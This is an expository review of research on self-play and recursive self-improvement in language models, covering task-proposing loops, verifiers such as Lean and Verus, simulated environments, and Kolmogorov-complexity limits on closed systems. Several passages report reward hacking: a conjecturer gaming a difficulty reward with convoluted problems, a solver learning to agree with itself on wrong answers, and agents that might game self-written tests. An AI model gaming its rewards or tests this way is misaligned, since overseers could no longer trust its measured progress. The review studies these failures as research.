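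The tasks did get harder during training. Chae and colleagues gave 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training to both the original 7B model and the trained one. Success rates were lower and answers were longer on tasks from later stages. Because the same two models attempted every task, the trend reflects a change in the tasks. Chae and colleagues also replaced Absolute Zero's reward with one like R-Zero's, which peaks at a success rate of one half, and validation accuracy fell by 2%. Improving how the reward depends on difficulty is therefore unlikely to solve the whole problem.

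*Survive or Collapse* (2026) argues that stability depends less on rewards than on which tasks the system allows into training. It reports that giving the proposer access to the true answers can make training collapse sooner if the solver is still rewarded for agreeing with itself rather than for matching those answers. The proposer then supplies clean, well-formed tasks, and the solver learns fastest from these to agree with itself on wrong answers.

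### Learnable information by round

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a loop stalls when it produces more data without giving the solver more to learn. They measure how much there is to learn using epiplexity, the amount of reusable structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

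Their example of a loop with nothing left to learn is a proposer that keeps writing f(x) = x. They attribute this behaviour to Absolute Zero, but Zhao and colleagues report something slightly different. In a variant they abandoned, the proposer had to build new programs out of old ones, and the new program often returned the old one's output unchanged, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). The task looked like a composition of two programs but was no harder than the original.

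Liu and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's method for nine rounds with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows both roles' rewards on abduction tasks and the epiplexity, in thousands of bits, of all three task types.

| Round | Solver reward, abduction | Proposer reward, abduction | Epiplexity, abduction | Epiplexity, deduction | Epiplexity, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.147 | −0.152 | 48.8 | 146.2 | 75.7 |
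| 2 | 0.569 | −0.181 | 49.4 | 156.3 | 76.7 |
| 3 | 0.733 | −0.297 | 49.2 | 148.9 | 458.9 |
| 4 | 0.775 | −0.320 | 162.5 | 157.4 | 459.6 |
| 5 | 0.847 | −0.356 | 50.2 | 45.4 | 76.5 |
| 6 | 0.900 | −0.395 | 177.6 | 45.2 | 76.7 |
| 7 | 0.878 | −0.419 | 181.3 | 151.7 | 462.1 |
| 8 | 0.908 | −0.459 | 183.3 | 151.8 | 77.2 |
| 9 | 0.941 | −0.458 | 49.2 | 160.0 | 474.3 |

The solver earns 1 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, so a reward of 0.941 means that at least 96% of its answers were right. In the first round, at least 43% were right if few answers were malformed. The proposer's reward fell over the same period. Both changes are what one would expect if the abduction tasks were becoming too easy for the solver. The solver's reward alone would suggest that training was going well.

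The epiplexity figures show no steady rise, which is Liu and colleagues' main point. Instead, the figure for each task type jumps between two levels, such as about 76 and about 460 for induction. The measurement method may partly explain these jumps. Liu and colleagues train a model on each round's tasks for several passes and take the reading from the pass where the combined description length of the model and its errors is lowest. If the minimum falls on a different pass in the next round, the reading can jump even when the tasks have barely changed. They acknowledge that epiplexity is new and not yet widely validated, and that learnable structure need not be useful for solving tasks.

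### Three proposed remedies

Liu and colleagues' first proposal relies on problems often being easier to set and check than to solve. For instance, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard. A modest proposer can therefore train a stronger solver. Liu and colleagues want the solver's improvements to flow back into the proposer and the verifier, so that the tasks and the checking keep pace with the solver. Their evidence is a theorem about functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and an experiment in which induction tasks contained much more learnable information than the other two types. Neither tests whether feeding improvements back prevents a plateau. The theorem's reach is also limited because, as they point out, a problem that is too hard to reverse looks like noise to the solver.

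They also propose that the model should grow during training, by adding parameters or reasoning for longer. In theory, a larger set of possible models can describe the same data at least as briefly as a smaller set it contains. But in their experiment, the measured information rose and then fell as the solver got larger. They attribute the fall to larger models memorising the data. This result is a reason to match a model's size to its tasks, but it does not show that steady growth will sustain a loop.

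The last proposal is to let the system look for outside material when it gets stuck, for example by retrieving documents about the problems the solver fails. Liu and colleagues support this with a theoretical argument and earlier work by others, but they do not test it in their own experiments. They describe those experiments as diagnostic, and no run combines the three remedies in a complete loop. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) takes a smaller step in the same direction. It keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer a few human-written examples and selects tasks of medium difficulty from both the human-written and the generated ones.

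### A loop that ran for 200 rounds

The best evidence against an unavoidable plateau comes from theorem proving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) agree that existing loops level off, but they attribute this to the proposer learning to exploit its reward. Over a long run, it writes artificially complicated problems that are hard for the solver but teach it little. These problems are the opposite of f(x) = x, and a reward based only on difficulty does not prevent them.

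Their system gives the same model a third role, the guide, which scores each new problem for how relevant it is to a set of target theorems that the solver has not yet proved and for how clean and natural it is. The solver writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step. In fewer than 80 rounds, the system passed the level at which their strongest ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline would have settled. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters solved more problems than a model with 671 billion parameters did with four attempts at each problem.

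The result contradicts the idea that self-play loops must stall within a few rounds. The system has a proof checker and a list of targets, so the result does not show that a loop can keep going without outside help. The guide uses the targets to choose which of the endless provable statements are worth practising on, whereas PowerPlay's acceptance test left that choice to the search. The guide's judgement of what is natural presumably comes from pretraining.

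### Extending ability or drawing it out

A higher score on the first attempt can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now reliably solves ones it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right.

Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and training raises that chance to 90% on half of them but lowers it to zero on the rest. Its average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model solves about 99% of the problems and the trained model only 50%.

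Chae and colleagues compared Absolute Zero's models with the originals in this way on two coding benchmarks and a mathematics competition. The trained models did better with few attempts. The originals did better with many, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that self-play narrowed the models' range. It also found no sign that self-play widened it.

They also give a proof that Absolute Zero cannot teach a model to solve a problem if the original model gives every right answer a probability of zero. In the proof, each update multiplies the probability of every possible answer by a weight that reflects its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. An answer that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, whatever tasks the proposer writes.

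The proof is valid for updates of that form, but it constrains real language models less than it appears to, because they normally give every possible text some probability and the condition of exactly zero seldom applies. Chae and colleagues therefore add a version for answers whose probability starts below a small threshold. It limits how much the total probability of such answers can grow in one update, but growth of 10% per update would still multiply a probability by about 10²⁰ over 500 updates, so the limit alone does not stop unlikely answers from becoming likely. The proof also treats each problem separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Absolute Zero's models improved at mathematics without attempting any mathematics benchmark problems in training, which shows how much practice on one task can change the answers to another.

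A reward can reinforce a right answer only if the solver sometimes produces one. Several of Zhao and colleagues' results fit the view that their loop mainly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The gains were larger for stronger starting models and small for Llama, and most of the gains remained when the proposer received no training.

The distinction between drawing out abilities a model already has and extending them is less sharp for problems with many steps. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate to 90% per step, it would succeed about once in eight. The model could already produce every step after pretraining, but finding the whole proof would have taken too many attempts to be practical.

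For an observer with a fixed set of problems and a fixed number of attempts, that improvement is a gain, wherever the steps came from. Bailey and colleagues' prover seems to have made gains of this kind, since it went beyond the level that ordinary reinforcement learning approached. These gains don't establish whether it can now prove theorems that were out of the original model's reach. Testing that would require giving the original model as much computation for repeated attempts as the 200 rounds of self-play used, and seeing which theorems only the trained model had proved.

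## Verifiers and environments as the source of outside information

Bailey and colleagues' prover writes its own practice theorems, but a proof checker determines which of its proofs are correct. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that recursive training leads to improvement only if something like a proof checker can show that the model is wrong. They use "grounding" to mean corrective influence from a source other than the model's current output. People can provide it, but so can a sensor reading or a failed experiment.

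### Three kinds of loop

Zenil and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a system can learn from what it generates.

- **Closed distributional loop:** the model generates examples, and its successor trains to match them.
- **Externally evaluated loop:** the model may generate nearly all the data, but something independent of it decides what counts as success, such as the rules of a game, a benchmark or a measurement.
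- **Mechanism-seeking loop:** the system builds an explicit hypothesis, such as an equation or a program, derives new predictions from it, and uses observation or formal checking to eliminate hypotheses that fail.

Training a model to match its own output distribution doesn't push it towards better answers. If a model answers a question with 12 half the time and 15 the other half, a successor that matches it exactly will do the same. A successor trained on a small sample might drift towards 12, but nothing in the training favours the correct answer. R-Zero's majority vote is a borderline case, because it pushes the solver towards one answer but takes that answer from the solver itself.

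The last kind of loop requires choosing a good test. Suppose a system has measured y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. The rules y = x and y = x² both fit. Repeating either measurement cannot distinguish them, but measuring at x = 2 can, because the rules predict 2 and 4. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system studying an unfamiliar physical process may also have to decide which variables to measure and which instruments to build. They discuss physical experiments only in principle. An experiment shows what happened in one apparatus on one occasion, and the result may be an artefact of the measurement.

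### How much one check can tell

The amount of information in a pass/fail check depends on how predictable the result is. If a learner succeeds with probability p, one result gives it on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin flip.

| Success rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per check |
|---|---|---|---|
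| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.014 | 0.08 |

A pass on a very hard task is informative but rare, so a learner with a success rate of 0.01 needs about 12 checks for each bit of information. This is another reason to prefer tasks of medium difficulty, which also have the highest learnability score, p(1 − p). Each check also shows only whether the attempt was right, so a failed proof gets the same result whether the mistake is in its first line or its last.

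A learner can learn from a proof checker even though the checker is a fixed program. With unlimited time, a learner that knew the program could work out every result in advance, but a learner with limited time cannot. The checker's results can therefore be useful even though, by the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about the outside world.

Zenil and colleagues reply that real learners have limited computation. They give the example of a list of 1,024 digits that are all 0 except for a single 1. The list contains the 10 bits needed to state where the 1 is, but how much of that information a learner gets depends on how many digits it can inspect. On average, it gets about 0.01 bits from one digit and 5.5 bits from 512, and it gets all 10 from 1,023.

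A proof checker helps a language model in the same way that the rules of Go help a self-play program with limited time. Each check can give the model information it could not work out itself, but only about what follows from the axioms and rules. A check could not, for example, provide the boiling point of an unfamiliar liquid.

### Programs with proofs

Programmers usually check code by running tests. Tests cover only some inputs, so a wrong program can pass, and this matters most when correct programs are rare. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and one wrong program in ten. If 1% of a learner's programs are correct, 10.9% will pass, and a learner that trained on all of those would be training on wrong programs more than nine times in ten.

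*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) replaced tests with formal verification. Each task is a specification, a mathematical statement of the permitted inputs and the required output. The solver writes a Rust program with a proof, and a tool called Verus checks that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. A round has four steps.

1. The solver makes ten attempts at each specification in the pool.
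2. Verus checks the attempts, and the original model trains on one accepted solution per specification.
3. The system labels each specification easy, medium, hard or impossible, according to the solver's success rate.
4. The proposer sees 12 labelled examples and writes new specifications at each level of difficulty. Verus removes any that are malformed.

Verus is sound but not complete, which means it never accepts a program that breaks its specification but may reject one that meets it. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained the solver only on accepted solutions and did not penalise it for rejected ones.

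The table shows first-attempt success rates, in percent, on two benchmarks not included in the training problems. AlphaVerus is an earlier system that relies on prompting with worked examples. The other rows use a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaVerus | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Training on the starting problems only, with verification | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Adding generated problems, with verification | 25.3 | 16.2 |
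| Adding generated problems, without verification | 11.3 | 7.8 |

Generated problems more than doubled the success rate on MBPP when the solver trained only on verified solutions, but the gain almost vanished when it trained on all its solutions, right or wrong. On HumanEval, the solver trained on unverified solutions did worse than the one that had no generated problems.

Difficulty labels mattered much less. Removing them lowered the average across all benchmarks and numbers of attempts from 43.3% to 40.9%. The proposer controlled difficulty only loosely, since the solver's average success rate was 0.55 on specifications meant to be easy and 0.36 on those meant to be hard.

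Updating the system between batches also seems to help. First-attempt success on the problems that started the loop was 21.0% when the proposer wrote 1,000 specifications all at once and 42.3% when it wrote the same number over five rounds. The five-round run also made more attempts at the starting problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better-chosen tasks.

A verified program is guaranteed only to meet its specification. If a specification for sorting required just that the output be in order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Verus would correctly accept that program, even though it would be useless for sorting.

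### Theorem provers and useful problems

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) trains a model as both a conjecturer, which writes mathematical statements, and a prover, which tries to prove them. A proof checker such as Lean verifies the proofs. The conjecturer trains on its earlier conjectures that pass filters for elegance and that the current prover can prove only occasionally.

The system proved 28.5% of the statements in the LeanWorkbook collection over a run that generated 51.3 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The previous best was 13.1%, from expert iteration, which alternates between attempting proofs and training on the successful ones. On PutnamBench, a set of harder problems from a university competition, the final model solved only 8 of 644 with 3,200 attempts at each.

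Correct proofs do not ensure a good range of problems. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the prompting statements are diverse, and that the shifting mix can make training unstable. Self-play theory offers limited help because most of it concerns opponents, whereas a conjecturer and a prover cooperate, as *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) observes.

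Leaving a conjecturer untrained is one way to keep it from drifting. AlphaProof, a theorem prover that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, practises on variants of a hard problem. According to Bailey and colleagues, a fixed version of the language model Gemini writes the variants. When they froze the conjecturer in their own system, the system still did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that the frozen conjecturer could write, so it had fewer and fewer problems left to learn from.

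Bailey and colleagues measured a different risk, that training the conjecturer teaches it to exploit its reward. Their difficulty reward is zero if every attempt at a problem fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate. When they removed the guide, which scores problems for relevance and clarity, the conjecturer learned to earn this reward with long, tangled statements. The share of problems whose conclusions joined several claims with "or" rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the target theorems, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

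These statements gave the solver more problems to train on but helped it less. Bailey and colleagues estimated that the version without the guide would eventually solve 65.5% of the targets, compared with 67.1% for the full system. The difference is small but larger than the 1.1 points they treat as uncertainty in such estimates. When the conjecturer was also not shown the unsolved targets, training on its problems worked no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

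The flaw was in the reward for difficulty, not in Lean, since the solver's proofs of these statements were valid. A better proof checker could not have fixed the flaw, because a theorem's value as practice depends on more than whether it has a valid proof.

### Saved states as checkpoints

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated environments to check tasks that involve changing something, such as finding an object in a house and moving it. A proposer explores the environment, chooses a task and carries it out. The system saves the state of the environment after each subtask that the proposer declares and again at the end. The solver starts from the same initial state and sees only the task description. It gets a reward of 1 if its final state matches the saved final state, and otherwise a reward equal to the share of subtasks it completed.

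This makes the proposer's tasks achievable by construction, much as PAIRED used a second student to show that a maze had a solution. The solver can also learn more from its failures. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and learns from differences in their rewards. With a success rate of 0.01, eight attempts all fail about 92% of the time, and the solver learns nothing from a pass/fail reward. Suppose instead that the reward depends on how many of three subtasks an attempt completes, and that failed attempts complete zero, one or two with equal probability. The chance that eight failures all earn the same reward is 3 × (1/3)⁸, or about 0.05%.

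Liu and colleagues tested the method on household tasks (ALFWorld), elementary science tasks (ScienceWorld) and tasks across simulated phone and web applications (AppWorld). The table gives success rates in percent. The first two columns are for a 4-billion-parameter model and the last is for a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
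| R-Zero, with the most common final state as the answer | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging, with a fixed proposer | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

In AppWorld, Explorer-Zero came close to training on human-written tasks, but it remained behind in all three environments. The combination in the last row did best, although part of its lead may come from its 200 extra training steps.

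A simpler version shows why the proposer needs to act. In that version, the proposer wrote tasks without exploring, and the most common final state served as the answer. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 4.8% on ScienceWorld, below its score with no training. Letting the proposer carry out its tasks raised the score to 24.7%, and adding subtasks raised it to 42.9%. Each change altered both the tasks and the checking, so these figures do not separate the two effects.

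The saved state shows that an outcome is reachable, but not that the task description matches it. The filter checks that the applications and objects in the description came up during the proposer's run, which would not catch every mismatch. In AppWorld, the check compares only applications that the task mentions and that the proposer changed, so a solver could earn full marks even if it also deleted something in another application. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not measure whether a task is safe or appropriate.

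The simulator can also be wrong. If a simulated kettle boiled water at 80 °C, the proposer would save a state with water boiling at that temperature, and the solver would earn its reward by reproducing it. More practice in the same simulator would not expose the error.

### Answers from documents

Documents can supply facts that a proof checker cannot. Bailey and colleagues list SPICE (2025) among the systems that base their generated problems on real data. Liu and colleagues cite Dr. Zero (2026) as a system that takes the answers to search questions from retrieved evidence.

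Suppose a proposer reads a page about a railway and asks when the line opened, and the solver has to answer without seeing the page. If the page gives 1908 but most of the solver's answers are 1912, grading by majority vote would reinforce the error. Grading against the page would correct it, so the loop can teach the model a fact it didn't have.

This kind of check shows only that an answer agrees with a document. If the document has the wrong date, or the proposer misreads it, the solver learns the mistake. Documents also cannot settle questions that nobody has written about, although a solver may combine facts from several documents into a conclusion that none of them contains.

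### Hints in place of a verifier

Requests such as "write a friendly complaint to my landlord" have no correct answer to check. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to do without an outside verifier by comparing a model's answers with and without a hint. The proposer writes a request and a hint. The generator, a separate model, answers the request alone, and the system measures how much less likely that answer becomes when the generator also sees the hint:

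δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request, hint)].

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repetitive requests. The generator then writes a second answer with the hint and trains to prefer it to the first, so it learns to give such answers without a hint.

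The weakness is that δ measures how much a hint changes an answer, not whether the answer gets better. If the request is for the capital of Australia and the hint is the false claim that it is Sydney, the answer "Canberra" becomes much less likely and δ is high. Training on that pair would teach the generator the wrong capital.

The system discards the half of the pairs with the highest δ. This would probably remove such a blatant case, but a subtler error could remain. The filter also means that the proposer trains to produce high values of δ while the generator learns only from the lower ones. Training on the lower half gave an average score of 35.0%. When Huang and colleagues trained on the upper half instead, the average was 34.0%, almost the same as the untrained model's 33.9%.

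They also prove that the generator can come close to the best possible policy if the requests cover a wide enough range and the hinted answers are nearly always better. The remaining gap depends on how often the hinted answers are not better. Nothing in the loop measures this, so the theorem assumes what a verifier would otherwise check.

After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 33.9% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8% to 43.9% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen improved from 7.2% to 12.4% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition but became slightly worse at open-ended chat. Llama's largest gain was in chat, where its score rose from 24.1% to 27.9%. Another language model judged the chat answers, so this gain means the judge preferred Llama's answers more often.

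The comparison between G-Zero and R-Zero depends on how the measures are weighted. R-Zero's average for Qwen was 32.6%, below the untrained model, but four of the seven measures come from a single instruction-following test. If chat, instruction following and mathematics count equally, the untrained model scores 23.5%, R-Zero 23.4% and G-Zero 24.7%. G-Zero still leads, but R-Zero is only 0.1 percentage points below the untrained model.

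### What the learner did not generate

The share of human-made data is a poor measure of how much a loop depends on outside help. Zenil and colleagues show this with a model whose next distribution is a weighted average of its current one and a fixed outside one. Outside weights that shrink to zero can still eliminate the error if their sum grows without bound. With weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its starting value, so it approaches zero. With weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its starting value.

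A proof checker does not fit this calculation because it contributes no training text, but it can still correct a learner that has written all of its own training data. The table lists what each learner produced and what it relied on besides pretraining, which all four had.

| System | Generated in the loop | Supplied from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Propose, Solve, Verify | New specifications, programs and proofs | 274 starting problems derived from human-written ones, and Verus |
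| Bailey and colleagues' prover | Practice theorems and proofs | 3,323 target theorems, Lean and the guide's instructions |
| Explorer-Zero | Tasks, checkpoints and solutions | The simulated environments and the rules for comparing states |
| G-Zero | Requests, hints and answers | A prompt that lists kinds of request, and the rule that hinted answers are better |

Some outside help is easy to miss. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they looked for flaws in the generated problems and told the guide to mark them down. The guide's scores therefore reflected human judgements about what makes a good exercise, although no person scored the problems during the final run. Explorer-Zero needs no human-written tasks, but it practises in worlds that people built. Liu and colleagues note that generating the data for AppWorld took five months of human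 effort.

These systems generate most of their own tasks and solutions, but the standard of success comes from outside. Even G-Zero, which has no outside verifier, depends on a rule that its designers chose and that the loop cannot test. The strongest results come from systems in which a program or an environment can reject the model's output. When Wilf and colleagues stopped rejecting wrong solutions in Propose, Solve, Verify, most of its gains disappeared.

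A fixed standard is enough for a fixed kind of task. A chess program, for example, never needs better rules of chess. Zenil and colleagues consider broad self-improvement the difficult case because the evaluator may also have to improve. A system that moves into new fields will need new tests, and if it writes them itself, it needs another source of information to show when a test is wrong.

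## Limits on the task generator and the learner taken together

A program that writes its own tasks and learns from them is still one program. Unless something comes in from outside, everything the task generator writes follows from the code and data that it and the learner started with. A sceptic can therefore accept that self-written tasks change the training distribution and still apply each limit to the generator and learner as a whole. Some definitions of recursive self-improvement require this isolation. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, asked for a simulation of recursive self-improvement that excluded both an outside fitness function and outside information on how to improve.

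### Practice before an unstructured test

Suppose the observer judges the generator and learner together on the eight functions from {a, b, c} to {0, 1}, weighted equally. Before the test, the generator may write millions of practice functions for the learner to study. This practice can change only which search the learner uses in the test. Every search that never repeats a query finds a 1 within two queries in 3/4 of the functions, so any choice among these searches, or any random mixture of them, also averages 3/4. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore applies to the generator and learner together, provided that practice does not query the test functions.

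If the observer's problems have structure, practice can raise the score when the generator's tasks share that structure. But the learner that practised only on non-decreasing functions could not discover that its assumption was wrong. Likewise, a closed pair of generator and learner cannot check from the inside whether the generator's rule fits the observer's problems.

### How much a closed system can add to its own description

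The Kolmogorov complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and stops. A string of n ones has low complexity because a program of about log n bits can print it, as *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) explains.

Let s₀ be the complete starting state of a closed system, including its code, network weights and stored tasks. If the system is deterministic, each state fixes the next one. A program can then print the state after t steps, s_t, from a description of s₀, the number t and an instruction to run the system for t steps. Therefore

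K(s_t) ≤ K(s₀) + log₂ t + c,

where c is a small overhead for the instruction and for marking where the number ends.

Suppose the starting state takes 10^12 bits to describe, about the size of 62.5 billion 16-bit network weights. Running the system for 10^12 steps adds only about 40 bits to the bound. The bound covers the generator's archive of tasks as well as the learner, because both are part of s_t.

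In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms and prints the winner. The winner may be far more intricate than its ancestors, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than that of the program, since "the winner of this tournament" describes it completely. Yudkowsky claims that no closed system can increase its complexity without a source of true randomness. This is slightly too strong for a single state, because if a counter starts at zero and adds one at each step, describing its state after t steps takes about log₂ t bits for most values of t. The exception for randomness matters more, because a system that records a million coin flips gains about a million bits of complexity but no skill.

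### The argument on LessWrong

Twitter user Anton (@atroyn) argued from Kolmogorov complexity that recursive self-improvement is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of his five-step argument.

1. Intelligence is the ability to predict the world correctly from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
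3. A more intelligent program must have a higher complexity than a less intelligent one.
4. Recursive self-improvement therefore requires a program that writes a successor more complex than itself.
5. No program can do this.

Step 5 is correct, apart from a small constant, for a program that receives no outside data. The LessWrong post rejects step 3. An ideal reasoner needs only a short program that states how plausible each hypothesis is before any evidence and how to update on evidence. A flawed reasoner can be much more complex, because a full description of it has to include its particular mistakes. One commenter gave the example of predicting the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program that stores a hundred points on the path and joins them with straight lines can be more complex than one that uses the formula for a parabola, yet predict less accurately.

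Yampolskiy linked capability to complexity, as in step 3, when he asked whether a system can invent "a more capable and so a more complex system". He called this the fundamental open problem of the field. If greater capability does not require greater complexity, the problem is easier than his wording suggests.

Another commenter defended a narrower version of Anton's argument. Suppose the first program is the shortest one that reaches a given accuracy. A more accurate program then cannot be shorter, and if it has to be much longer, the first program cannot write it. A reply pointed out that the first self-improving AI is unlikely to be the shortest possible program at its level, since people will have written it. The narrower argument is sound, but it applies only to programs that are already as short as possible for their accuracy.

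Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. Suppose AlphaZero had taken its random choices from a stored seed and run its steps in a fixed order. Describing the player after 44 million games of chess would then take only about 25 more bits than describing the starting program, enough to state the number of games. By this measure, training added almost no complexity, although the program went from random moves to beating Stockfish.

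The same is true of mathematics. A short program can list every proof from a set of axioms in order of length, so the axioms already determine all the theorems, and a theorem that nobody has proved yet counts as nothing new. If the shortest proof of a conjecture had 1,000 symbols from an alphabet of 50, there would be about 10^1699 texts of that length to search. A learner that found the proof would have become much more capable, though its complexity would have barely increased.

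Some problems remain out of reach, such as the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. A solver of k bits cannot do this correctly for every program of up to n bits if n is much larger than k. Suppose it could. We could then write a program that uses the solver to find all the programs of up to n bits that stop, runs them, and prints a string that none of them prints. This new program would be only slightly longer than k bits, so it would be one of the programs it runs, and it would have to print a string that it does not print, which is impossible.

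Yudkowsky accepts this limit but denies that more outside data would remove it. He argues that even if a light in the sky flashed the right answers to the halting problem, a system that could not check them would have to trust the light from the start. He also accepts that a self-improving mind without senses could not find the busy beaver number for machines with 100 states.

Outside data matter more for facts that the starting state does not determine. If a closed system has to guess ten fair coin flips it has not observed, its chance of getting them all right stays at one in 1,024 however long it runs.

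### A fixed or growing set of solutions

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, look for a limit in the solutions a system can reach. They study coding agents, in which a language model repeatedly revises a program with the help of a scaffold, meaning the tools, tests and prompts around the model. Let V(z) be the quality of a draft z, from 0 to 1, and suppose that round t raises the expected quality by at least η_t. The gains cannot add up to more than the room left above the first draft, z₀:

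η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀).

A draft that starts with a score of 0.4 out of 1 can gain 0.05 at most 12 times, or 0.01 at most 60 times, so the gains must shrink towards zero. The score can also level off well below 1. Gains of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on add up to only 0.2, which would leave this draft at 0.6.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues derive from this what they call a stationarity dichotomy. Improvement saturates if quality has a fixed ceiling, but quality grows without bound if each round raises it by at least some fixed amount. They associate saturation with a fixed set of reachable edits and unbounded growth with an expanding set.

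Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues checked the algebra in Lean, but the proof does not cover how a set of edits might grow. It assumes that the gains continue and derives the consequences. Gains cannot continue at a constant rate on a scale from 0 to 1, since a gain of 0.01 per round from 0.4 would pass 1 after 61 rounds. Escaping saturation therefore requires a score without a maximum. With such a score, however, even a fixed set of reachable solutions does not guarantee saturation. Suppose the reachable solutions are the whole numbers and the score is the number itself. Adding one in each round gives a constant gain, although the set never changes. The result thus depends on an assumption about whether the score has a ceiling, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge.

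Their claim about real agents rests on two more assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can enlarge the set of reachable edits while the model's weights stay frozen.
- A frozen model has a best possible quality that no scaffold it can build will exceed.

To illustrate the first, they describe an agent held up by a test that fails at random. The agent writes a script that isolates the test, which lets it check edits in later rounds that it could not check before. If both assumptions hold, a frozen model will eventually level off, but it may improve suddenly before then. Nobody has tested either assumption.

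The experiments show that current agents level off, but not why. In one experiment, an agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software faults, with five runs per fault in each of six conditions. The table gives the average gain in the best score so far.

| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

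The decline could come from the tasks rather than a ceiling, because solved tasks add zero to the later averages and the unsolved ones are harder. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a company, where the amount of changed code tended to fall from one saved version to the next. But it also fell in 9,395 human programming sessions from before AI tools, so the pattern may just be how people and machines edit code.

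Neither study held the model fixed while adding new capabilities to the scaffold, so growth of the reachable set is assumed, not shown. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose such an experiment but did not run it. It would measure the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts by each of four agents: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write tools and keep them. If the share were the same for all four, the hypothesis would fail for these scaffolds.

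They also suggest that an AI could avoid a plateau by writing increasingly complex tests for itself. Such tests might enlarge the set of solutions it can reach, or they might replace the target the observer judges it by. Their account allows for both, but only the first could produce a gain, since the second would just redefine the target. They warn that a system that rewrites its own tests may learn to game them.

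### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any desired capability under three conditions:

- **Feedback:** it is informative enough to learn from, and it stays aligned with the observer's assessment.
- **Coverage:** the agent's experience includes enough of what the observer cares about.
- **Scale:** the agent has sufficient capacity, computation and time.

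Schaul's example is a theorem prover that the observer judges only on whether it has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The prover can turn consequences of its axioms into usable proofs, lemmas and skills without becoming a more complex system, so its improvement is compatible with the Kolmogorov bound. The example assumes that a proof exists and that the prover's growing body of results will reach it. Schaul concedes that the example avoids most of the difficulty about feedback, because a proof checker supplies reliable answers.

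Most areas of language have no such checker. Schaul says no current method of training language models provides feedback good enough for a closed system. Predicting the next word gives reliable feedback, but it doesn't match what people want from a model. Human preferences match by definition, but collecting them requires input from outside, so the system is no longer closed. A model trained to imitate those preferences would keep it closed, but the agent could learn to exploit that model's errors, and more practice would not correct them.

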